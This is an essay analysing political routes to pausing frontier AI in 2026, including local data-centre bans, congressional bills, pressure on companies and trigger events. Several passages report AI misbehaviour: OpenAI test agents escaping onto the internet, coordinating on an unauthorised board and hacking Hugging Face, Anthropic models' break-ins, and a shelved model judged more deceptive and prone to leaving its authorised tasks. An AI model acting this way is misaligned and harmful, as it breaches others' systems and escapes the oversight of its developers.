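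Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, far less than a large AI training site needs. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) says voters worried about water and electricity use, land, noise and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises bills and pollution. *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (Austin McCoy, 2026) presents the votes as part of a wider revolt against the power of technology billionaires. None of the three treats extinction as a motive.

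The result of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how one-sided the country is, because towns with organised opponents are more likely to vote on data centres. But opposition extends beyond those towns. According to Trapnell, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

These votes are a clear case of forcing, because a developer can't build in a town that has banned data centres, whatever he or the town council thinks of the arguments. Campaigners against data centres have had an easier time than campaigners for a pause, probably because the harm is local and visible, the people who suffer it can vote for the ban themselves, and they can see afterwards whether they won.

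One town's ban mostly moves a data centre somewhere else, but state action or many local bans at once could slow AI development. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity, Hashim reports. Union leaders have joined Bernie Sanders in pressing Congress for a national moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*.

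A national moratorium would resemble PauseAI's idea of stopping the industry through its supply chain, but companies would have many more ways around it. They could still train models on the chips they already have, find more efficient methods or build abroad. And if voters wanted the moratorium because of electricity bills, it could end as soon as someone found a way to lower the bills.

### Did AI decide any votes?

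Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms, and analysts disagree about whether AI contributed much. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

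The best evidence for Hashim's view is a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article published just before the election. Voters could name any issue as the most important for their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, compared with 22% for the economy. The share naming AI or data centres was slightly higher in battleground states, but still below 1%.

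If 1% of voters in South Carolina's race had switched from Graham to Andrews because of AI, the gap between them would have moved by two percentage points. Andrews won by 4.4 points, so AI can't have decided the race through these voters alone, though it could have influenced others who ranked it second or third.

The campaigns acted as if AI mattered to voters. In its published guidance to outside groups, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. One advert in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns can misjudge voters, but they had money at stake and more detailed private polling than outsiders see.

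*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests the reasonable middle position that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger at corruption. AI probably added something to the Democrats' margin. Measuring how much would require comparing races with heavy AI advertising to similar races without it, and even then a national swing this large might hide the difference.

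A legislator deciding how to vote in 2027 won't have that answer either, and will act on what she believes happened. Some of the winners mentioned AI in their victory speeches, which suggests they think it helped them. Even a mistaken belief of this kind can give a constituency influence, but only until another election disproves it.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. Hashim and his co-authors point to gun safety and abortion, which have enough single-issue voters to swing elections even though most people rank other issues higher. But those voters have had decades to organise, and they reliably punish politicians who cross them. No member of Congress has yet clearly lost a seat for opposing an AI pause.

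### What is before Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward four main proposals on frontier AI, and only the Sanders–Casar bill would impose a pause.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Could it stop a training run? | How it falls short of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bans superintelligence and halts advanced AI until a new department sets safety rules | Yes | Covers only the United States, and the halt ends once rules exist |
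| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets regulators limit the growth of capabilities | Yes, if regulators choose to | Nothing stops automatically, and most powers start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Probably not | Companies could go on training and using models internally |
| FRONTIER Act | Relies on independent checks and lets the government block dangerous models | Probably not | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

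The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence as well as systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Frontier models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator might apply the ban to systems companies sell today. Under the bill, the new department would also have to work with the State Department on an international ban.

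Some in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, asked for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors. When the bill appeared, Republicans still controlled Congress, and Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

The other three bills are more ordinary safety laws, though strong ones. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act has the strictest rule on releases, but people who fear extinction worry at least as much about what a company does before release, when it may use a new model to help build the next one. The latest version of the FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic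 risk from self-improving AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. It would let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit inputs such as computing power, and a limit of zero growth would be a pause. It is also the only one with a Republican backer. But if Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its powers wouldn't take effect until September 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but might choose not to.

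All four proposals will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim expects a bill with tough safety standards and compulsory testing to pass within a few months. He estimated that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. If so, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. Overriding a presidential veto would take every Democrat, 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans.

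That makes Donald Trump the main obstacle to a pause. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that in September he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Yet according to Hashim and colleagues, his administration already uses something like the release approvals in the MONITOR Act. He might therefore sign a law on testing or licensing, but would very probably veto one that halted development.

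The movement also risks a weaker law passing before January. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill while they still had the majority. Later that month, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent a stronger law.

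A stronger safety law could have a similar effect on the campaign for a pause, because it would probably satisfy many of the voters who now want a pause. The SAFE AI Act would at least leave campaigners something to demand afterwards, because regulators would already have the power to limit AI development. But campaigners would have to press these unelected officials through the president, who appoints them, or Congress, which controls their budget.

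## Putting pressure on AI companies

An AI company can stop a training run without a new law, so some campaigns pressure the companies directly. How well this works depends on what the company would lose by resisting or giving in. The disruption cost is what it loses while the pressure continues, such as sales, staff or reputation. The concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand.

Joseph Luders (2010), in *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, argued that the relative size of these costs generally predicts what a movement's target will do. In the simplest form of his model, the target yields when the disruption cost exceeds the concession cost.

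### Four kinds of target

Either cost can be high or low, which gives Luders four types of target. The AI examples here are invented.

| Disruption cost | Concession cost | Type | Expected response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Conformer | Follows local custom | A company publishes safety reports because its rivals do |
| High | Low | Accommodator | Gives in | A company pays for new power lines to calm an angry town |
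| Low | High | Resister | Refuses | A few hundred marchers ask a company to stop training |
| High | High | Vacillator | Switches between token concessions, negotiation and repression | Half of a company's researchers strike for a halt |

Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* applies the model to Northern Ireland. In October 1968, police beat civil rights marchers in Derry in front of television cameras, and the British government pressed Northern Ireland's leaders for reform. Northern Ireland's prime minister, Terence O'Neill, then offered fairer housing allocation but not equal votes in local elections. The offer divided the movement. Moderates called a truce, while student radicals planned another march. A partial concession can therefore help a movement's target even if it leaves the main demand unmet.

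The model implied that William Craig, one of O'Neill's ministers, would waver, because he faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted. Instead he opposed the movement throughout and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that Luders underrates ideology and emotion. The head of an AI company who sees superintelligence as his life's work might also keep resisting when conceding would cost him less. That attachment could be counted as part of his concession cost, but nobody could measure it beforehand, so the model would predict less.

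### Lunch counters in the American South

In spring 1963 black residents of Birmingham, Alabama, boycotted the downtown stores while thousands marched against segregation. The police used dogs and fire hoses on the marchers, and the turmoil kept many white shoppers away too. In May business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms and to hire some black staff. This was a clear case of forcing, because Sidney Smyer, the property tycoon who led the push for a settlement, hadn't changed his mind about race. ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* quotes him as saying that month, "I'm still a segregationist."

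The historian Kevin Young (2024) argues that the whole civil rights movement won because it directly hurt white business owners. That may be too strong. Black people made up about three-quarters of bus passengers in Montgomery and stayed off the buses for a year, but the boycott ended only when the Supreme Court ruled bus segregation unconstitutional.

*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) compares 334 southern cities, which makes it a better test than any single city. Between 1 February and 14 April 1960, black students in 66 of those cities held sit-ins, occupying lunch counters and other places that excluded them. By the end of that year, the odds of desegregation were about five times as high in a city with sit-ins as in an otherwise similar city without them. If a city had a 10% chance of desegregating without a sit-in, it would have about a 36% chance with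 one.

The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 16 for the true ratio, based on its standard error. Another limitation is that sit-ins happened where students were well organised, and Biggs and Andrews could adjust only for differences they had measured. But the effect remained when they compared cities only with others in the same state.

Their results reflect both of Luders's costs. Desegregation was more likely where black residents had higher incomes, and so had more spending to withhold, although the finding on average income weakened under a stricter check. The odds of desegregation were about five-sixths lower where there was an organised white opposition group. Such groups presumably raised the concession cost, since a store that served black customers risked losing white ones.

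Stores were also afraid to desegregate alone. In Austin, the managers of two national chains refused to do so unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". In Nashville, six stores avoided this problem by desegregating on the same day, as a trial and without advance publicity. In Albany, Georgia, businesses tried to concede, but the city commission blocked them.

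### Cage-free eggs

Animal-welfare groups have used similar pressure against companies that buy eggs. They ask a supermarket, hotel or restaurant chain to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date. If it refuses, they picket its branches, publicise footage from farms and embarrass its executives until it signs, whether or not those executives care about hens.

By 2023 companies had made more than 2,000 such pledges worldwide, according to the Open Wing Alliance, the coalition behind many of the campaigns. It reported that companies had kept 89% of the pledges that had come due. That figure comes from a campaign group and relies heavily on companies' own reports. Several large American grocers fell well behind, and some American states require cage-free eggs anyway, so not all of the change was due to pledges. Still, 89% is high for promises that nobody could enforce in court.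 Campaigners kept track of the pledges and went back to companies that were late, so a company could still face disruption after it signed.

The egg campaigns asked companies for a concession that cost them little. Eggs are a small part of a hotel chain's spending, the deadline was often years away, and each new pledge meant one more rival would pay the same higher price. Changing eggs also doesn't stop a hotel chain from selling rooms, whereas an AI company that stops frontier training gives up its next product. The campaigns are therefore a more useful guide to winning small promises from AI companies, such as letting outsiders test their models, than to winning a halt.

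### Customers

Customers can cancel their subscriptions. In early March 2026, after OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. Posts about quitting drew tens of thousands of upvotes on Reddit, but Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported only about three dozen people at the protest outside OpenAI's headquarters.

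If all of them had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost less than $9,000 a year. Its annualised revenue had just reached $25 billion. A million cancellations would have cost it about $240 million a year, or roughly 1% of that revenue. A company growing so quickly could soon find a million new customers, while Birmingham's stores couldn't replace their black customers so easily.

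Many of the protesters had recently switched to another chatbot, and several were already loyal to Anthropic's Claude. Switching makes sense for someone who objects to a military contract, but for someone who fears extinction, it only moves money from one frontier developer to another. A boycott of every developer would avoid this, but most of the protesters Platformer interviewed used AI regularly, many of them daily, even though they were unusually motivated.

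A company can't do much to punish customers who leave, but it can try to win them back with small concessions. OpenAI reportedly went back to the Pentagon to negotiate more safeguards after its first attempt failed to reassure the public. In Luders's terms, OpenAI was an accommodator, because it could add safeguards and keep the contract. Boycotts seem better suited to small demands like this one.

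### Employees

Researchers are much harder to replace than subscribers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The episode shows that staff can overrule a board, but these employees wanted the company to continue as before, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. If they went on strike for a pause, they would be putting the value of their own shares at risk.

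In the July 2026 letter, AI company staff asked the US government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible, but they made no threats. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,386. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause".

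Some company leaders also supported the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The companies lost nothing while the letter circulated and would have lost little by agreeing with it. The letter may still have had some effect. Fortune reported that when Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace around the start of September, the company mentioned the letter and promised to say more within weeks about how it would contribute. But Amodei had signed the letter too, so this is weak evidence that staff influenced him.

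Staff have also objected to particular contracts. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). OpenAI took on the Pentagon work within days. In a leaked memo, Dario Amodei claimed that OpenAI had accepted weak safeguards because it "cared about placating employees". He later apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date. If he was right, OpenAI's staff had enough influence to get safeguards added but not to stop the deal.

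Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, analysed newspaper reports of worker action at Google and Microsoft. Workers have won some fights, such as getting Google to cancel Project Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China. Such wins have become rarer as the companies have adapted by retaliating more against workers who protest and signing contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to worker pressure. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

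Abdalla thinks a more radical group of workers could make the moderate ones more effective, and notes that tech workers' protests have been mild by the standards of labour history. His count may miss some of the workers' successes, because newspapers would rarely report quiet actions such as refusing to join a project.

Job candidates can also put pressure on AI companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that after a few candidates do this, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may cite a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The method also can't produce a halt, because it works by sending talented people to a frontier developer.

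Employees' leverage may not last. Axios reported that, by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. People still decide what to build and judge the results, but a strike becomes less of a threat as AI takes over more of the work. If researchers ever plan to strike, they would probably do better to act soon.

### Investors

Investors can withhold capital, and a company is probably most sensitive to them just before it sells shares to the public, when it has to describe its risks and bad publicity can lower the share price. On 18 November 2026, around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel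 and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The listing went ahead. The statement might have made some investors hesitate, but others could buy the shares they passed up. Karpf pointed out that by September Anthropic was leading the AI race and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters. An investor who worries about extinction can sell, but the buyer will probably worry less, so selling may leave the company with less cautious owners. Investors who keep their shares may have little say, because technology companies often give founders shares with extra votes.

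Protests can reduce a company's stock returns for a few weeks, according to a 2007 study by Brayden King and Sarah Soule that Biggs and Andrews cite. But Biggs and Andrews add that such studies don't show whether the losses are large enough to win real concessions. They probably wouldn't be large enough to make an AI company halt development, since its value depends on models it hasn't built yet.

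A general halt would also hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. A government that forced a halt might have to explain to voters why their pensions had fallen, which raises the concession cost for politicians as well as companies.

### Towns

A town can refuse permission to build a data centre, and voters in dozens of places restricted data centres in November. A company refused by one town can usually build in another, but no boycott of an AI company has come close to stopping a project.

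Companies can respond by suing, by lobbying for state or federal rules that override local ones, or by paying for the nuisance. In March 2026, several companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised at the White House to pay for the extra generating capacity their data centres need. Platformer reported that the pledge contains no penalties and relies on utilities and states to enforce it. The pledge looks like another accommodation, since paying for power costs the companies little compared with not building, and it may satisfy people who object only to their electricity bills.

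### A promise to stop if everyone stops

Most AI companies would resist a demand to halt, because a company that stopped alone would lose so much. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds 6–12 months. A company that stopped alone for half a year could lose its entire lead, along with many of the customers and researchers that a protest might have driven away.

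Stop the AI Race tries to lower that cost by making its demand conditional. It asks the chief executive of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). In July a crowd in the low hundreds marched from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's headquarters to make this demand. Sloan, a writer, said he wouldn't have joined a march with the vague message that AI is bad, but he liked that this one had a clear objective that companies could conceivably meet.

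This demand is much easier for the invented company head from earlier to accept. He would lose 60 points by stopping alone but only 10 in a joint halt. If he thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that every rival will agree, he loses only half a point on average by making the promise. A fairly small campaign could extract a promise like that, but mainly because he doesn't expect to have to keep it.

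"The same" is also ambiguous. It could mean pausing, in which case every company could make the promise and keep training while it waited for the others to stop. If it means making the promise, all of them would have to pause once the last one signed. Campaigners should insist on the second meaning and ask for a start date.

The "credibly" condition is harder to meet. Nashville's six stores could check on one another by looking at who was sitting at the lunch counter, but a company can train a model in a data centre its rivals never see. The staff letter acknowledged that the world lacks the tools to pace development. The demand also covers every major lab in the world, so a single Chinese or American company could block the pause by refusing. Competition law may also make American companies nervous about agreeing with one another to hold back products, so they would probably want government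 approval.

Anthropic has already come close to making the promise. In June its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that if systems for verifying a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An expectation is weaker than a commitment, and this one depends on verification systems that nobody has built. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think the statement was a genuine call to slow down and suspected that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

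Companies can withdraw even firm promises. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own under certain conditions, but dropped those commitments in February 2026, as the organisers of the November statement pointed out. The egg campaigns suggest that someone would have to keep watching the companies and punish any that backed out.

In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called for something similar. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. These legislators can put more pressure on the companies than a few hundred marchers can, because they can write another law.

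### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back that autumn. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

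OpenAI had good commercial reasons to be careful. Its agents had hacked other companies in July, and another incident with a model it knew to be unreliable would have been very hard to defend. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release doesn't stop a company from training the next model, so this delayed customers' access more than it paused development.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that someone could steal to copy it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively".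 He would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use what it learns. Both judgments can be right, since six weeks may hurt Anthropic a good deal commercially while giving the world almost no extra time, which makes this kind of delay a poor use of campaigners' leverage.

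Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. If it did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the forecasters would expect a median delay of about two weeks to fully automated AI research, and about four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a 37-day delay to superintelligence, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the figure isn't independent confirmation. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, and it is usually only slightly worse.

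These delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may matter more than the delays themselves. If those researchers use the time well, a short delay could help more than its length suggests.

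Little evidence ties either slowdown to public pressure. OpenAI cited its test results, and Amodei cited a higher standard of safety. His announcement came twelve days after the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, but he said the delay had started in November, so the decision may well have come before the statement. However, companies have reasons not to credit their critics, since admitting that a protest worked would invite more protests.

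Pressure could also have worked indirectly, through the prospect of regulation. By late November Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expects regulation can gain by acting early, because its practices may become the model for the law. Amodei's essay paired the delay with proposals for federal legislation. That fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the whole industry should slow down.

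Turner and De Fazio could test their ideas about O'Neill's government because they had its letters and the minutes of its meetings. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable records for 2026. If such records ever come out, perhaps through a lawsuit, they might show whether anyone at the companies' meetings mentioned the protesters.

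## How sudden events open the way for policy

PauseAI expects a worldwide halt to need a trigger event and an organised movement already in place to use it. A trigger event is a sudden event that draws mass attention to an issue and briefly makes new policy possible. Da Rui and Fournes made this claim shortly before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026, so the months that followed are an early test of it.

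### Policy windows and whirlwinds

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy. He thought new policy needs three things that usually develop separately:

- **A problem:** people come to see some condition as one the government should fix.
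- **A proposal:** specialists have worked out a measure, often years before anyone wanted it.
- **Favourable politics:** an election, a change in public mood or a shift among interest groups has made leaders willing to act.

When all three meet, a "policy window" opens, and someone with a ready proposal can get it adopted. The window soon closes, because attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough. A disaster mainly supplies the problem, so it may change nothing if there is no proposal or the leaders are hostile. Kingdon's account is easy to fit to any law after it has passed, so it is more useful for checking what is missing than for predicting success.

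In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), Mark and Paul Engler describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people join in than a movement's regular membership could explain. The phrase comes from Nicholas von Hoffman, a community organiser in Chicago. In 1961, Freedom Riders, who challenged segregation on long-distance buses, drew a far bigger crowd there than he had expected, and he urged his boss to set aside their slow, careful way of building an organisation.

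An event can both persuade a politician and force her to act. It gives her evidence of the danger and makes doing nothing politically riskier. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If so, a briefing that a legislator ignores today could still influence her after an accident.

### Fukushima and Germany's nuclear exit

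On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors only months earlier. Within days she suspended the extension and had the oldest reactors taken offline. In June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

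German campaigners had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and the Green party, which grew partly out of their movement, had helped pass an earlier phase-out law in 2002. On 12 March, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between a nuclear plant and Stuttgart, in a protest against Merkel's extension that organisers had planned long before. All three of Kingdon's conditions were in place: Fukushima supplied the problem, the 2002 law was a ready-made proposal, and a state election in Baden-Württemberg was two weeks away. The Greens won enough votes there to lead a German state for the first time.

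Merkel said Fukushima had changed her view of the risk, which would be persuasion. But according to leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, her economics minister linked the sudden policy change to the coming state elections, which would mean that electoral pressure forced the decision. The industry association said the minutes were wrong. Persuasion and electoral pressure may both have played a part.

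Other countries reacted differently to the same disaster. Britain, which lacked a comparable movement against nuclear power, kept planning new reactors, and the United States licensed new ones in 2012. Italians voted against nuclear power in June 2011, in a referendum that opponents had initiated before the accident. Japan itself shut its reactors but began restarting them in 2015.

This pattern supports PauseAI's claim, but the countries also differed in other ways. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany less than a quarter, so giving it up was much harder for France. That can't explain Britain's choice, since Britain relied on nuclear power even less than Germany did, but Germany's voting system made it easier for a small party like the Greens to win seats than Britain's did. The German movement also had a party in parliament and decades of mass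 protest behind it, so Fukushima is good evidence for the value of a movement that size but not of a few hundred volunteers.

### From the July break-in to the September warnings

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. More than 1,000 agents had found a way onto the internet, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, it said it expected such attacks to become more common (Rowe, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*,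 2026). Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at about the same time, and both companies paused some of their tests.

On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build this technology. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and added that the company did "not yet have a plan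 to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system's aims match what people want.

Their chief executives soon responded. On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvements in AI capabilities. Two days later, Sam Altman named losing control of the future to AI as one of two ways progress could go very badly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, say that public attention surged after Coxon's post and that the chief executives' statements increased it further.

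On 9 September Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the July break-in. On 15 September protesters took the warnings to Downing Street. On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By mid-October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risk and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents, as Hashim and Irwin noted. Irreplaceable's national walkout followed on 20 October.

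### What the warnings caused

It would be easy to credit Coxon with all of this, but some of it had begun before he resigned.

| What happened | What came before the warnings | What the warnings probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Announcement on 3 September, citing the July break-in | Attention, and perhaps endorsements from AI company staff |
| Hawley's inquiry | The break-in and METR's findings | Supporting arguments, and perhaps the timing |
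| Amodei's call for a slowdown | He had signed the staff letter in July | Possibly urgency |
| PauseAI UK's tens of thousands of sign-ups | A small existing group | Probably most of the surge |
| October walkout | Irreplaceable's launch in August | Quotes for its publicity, and probably some participants |

The bill is the clearest case where the order of events could mislead. After Coxon resigned, Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation, but he had announced the same bill the week before. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill he drafted in March, already cited expert warnings of catastrophe. The July break-in may have influenced the September bill, since the announcement describes the break-in at length, but Sanders wanted to slow AI before it happened.

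The warnings may have helped the bill find support. When Sanders and Casar published the text on 23 September, current AI company employees endorsed it. Cappelletti reported that one of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Coxon and Hubinger may have made it easier for colleagues elsewhere to speak publicly, though some might have endorsed the bill anyway.

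Hawley wrote to Altman that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR had published its findings two weeks earlier. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley also used the recent warnings about extinction to strengthen his case. But he was investigating the hack, and would probably have done so without the warnings.

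The sign-ups are the best evidence that the warnings mattered, because they came within days of the warnings, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had been public for seven weeks. Fresh reports of hacking may also have contributed. On 10 September, a woman "horrified" to read that day about the Anthropic researchers' warnings started a petition called *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* on Resistbot, a service that sends people's messages to politicians. The petition asks senators to co-sponsor Sanders's bill. It drew only 645 signatures, but it shows how an existing proposal can give alarmed people something to do.

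Public opinion shows less sign of lasting change. Attention can surge online without changing what most people vote about. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in late September as in February, and hardly any voters named AI as their top issue before the midterms.

By Kingdon's checklist, there was a problem and a proposal in September, but the politics were unfavourable. Republicans controlled Congress, and Roll Call reported that Trump had repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI the day before the bill's text appeared. The Congress that takes office in January will be friendlier, but the warnings will be four months old by then, and Trump can still veto a pause.

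### Whether movements must exist beforehand

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues for building a movement early, because the time in which anyone can slow AI is probably short and it takes a while to move money and turn it into effective organising. A group that starts recruiting organisers after a disaster may not have them ready until people have stopped paying attention.

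Sceptics reply that large protests often form quickly around news coverage, without years of small protests first. The Women's March of January 2017 began with Facebook posts after Donald Trump's election and brought millions of Americans onto the streets about ten weeks later. Some also fear that a tiny protest about an unfamiliar danger will lead people to see the cause as fringe. An early start may be worth little to a group that has stayed small for years.

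But experienced organisers soon took over planning the Women's March, and established groups brought their members. Irreplaceable's October walkout likewise drew on partners that already had members. Organisations that can call on people seem to need to exist beforehand, but they needn't have been working on AI. This supports building capacity in general more than it supports PauseAI's belief that its own work is indispensable.

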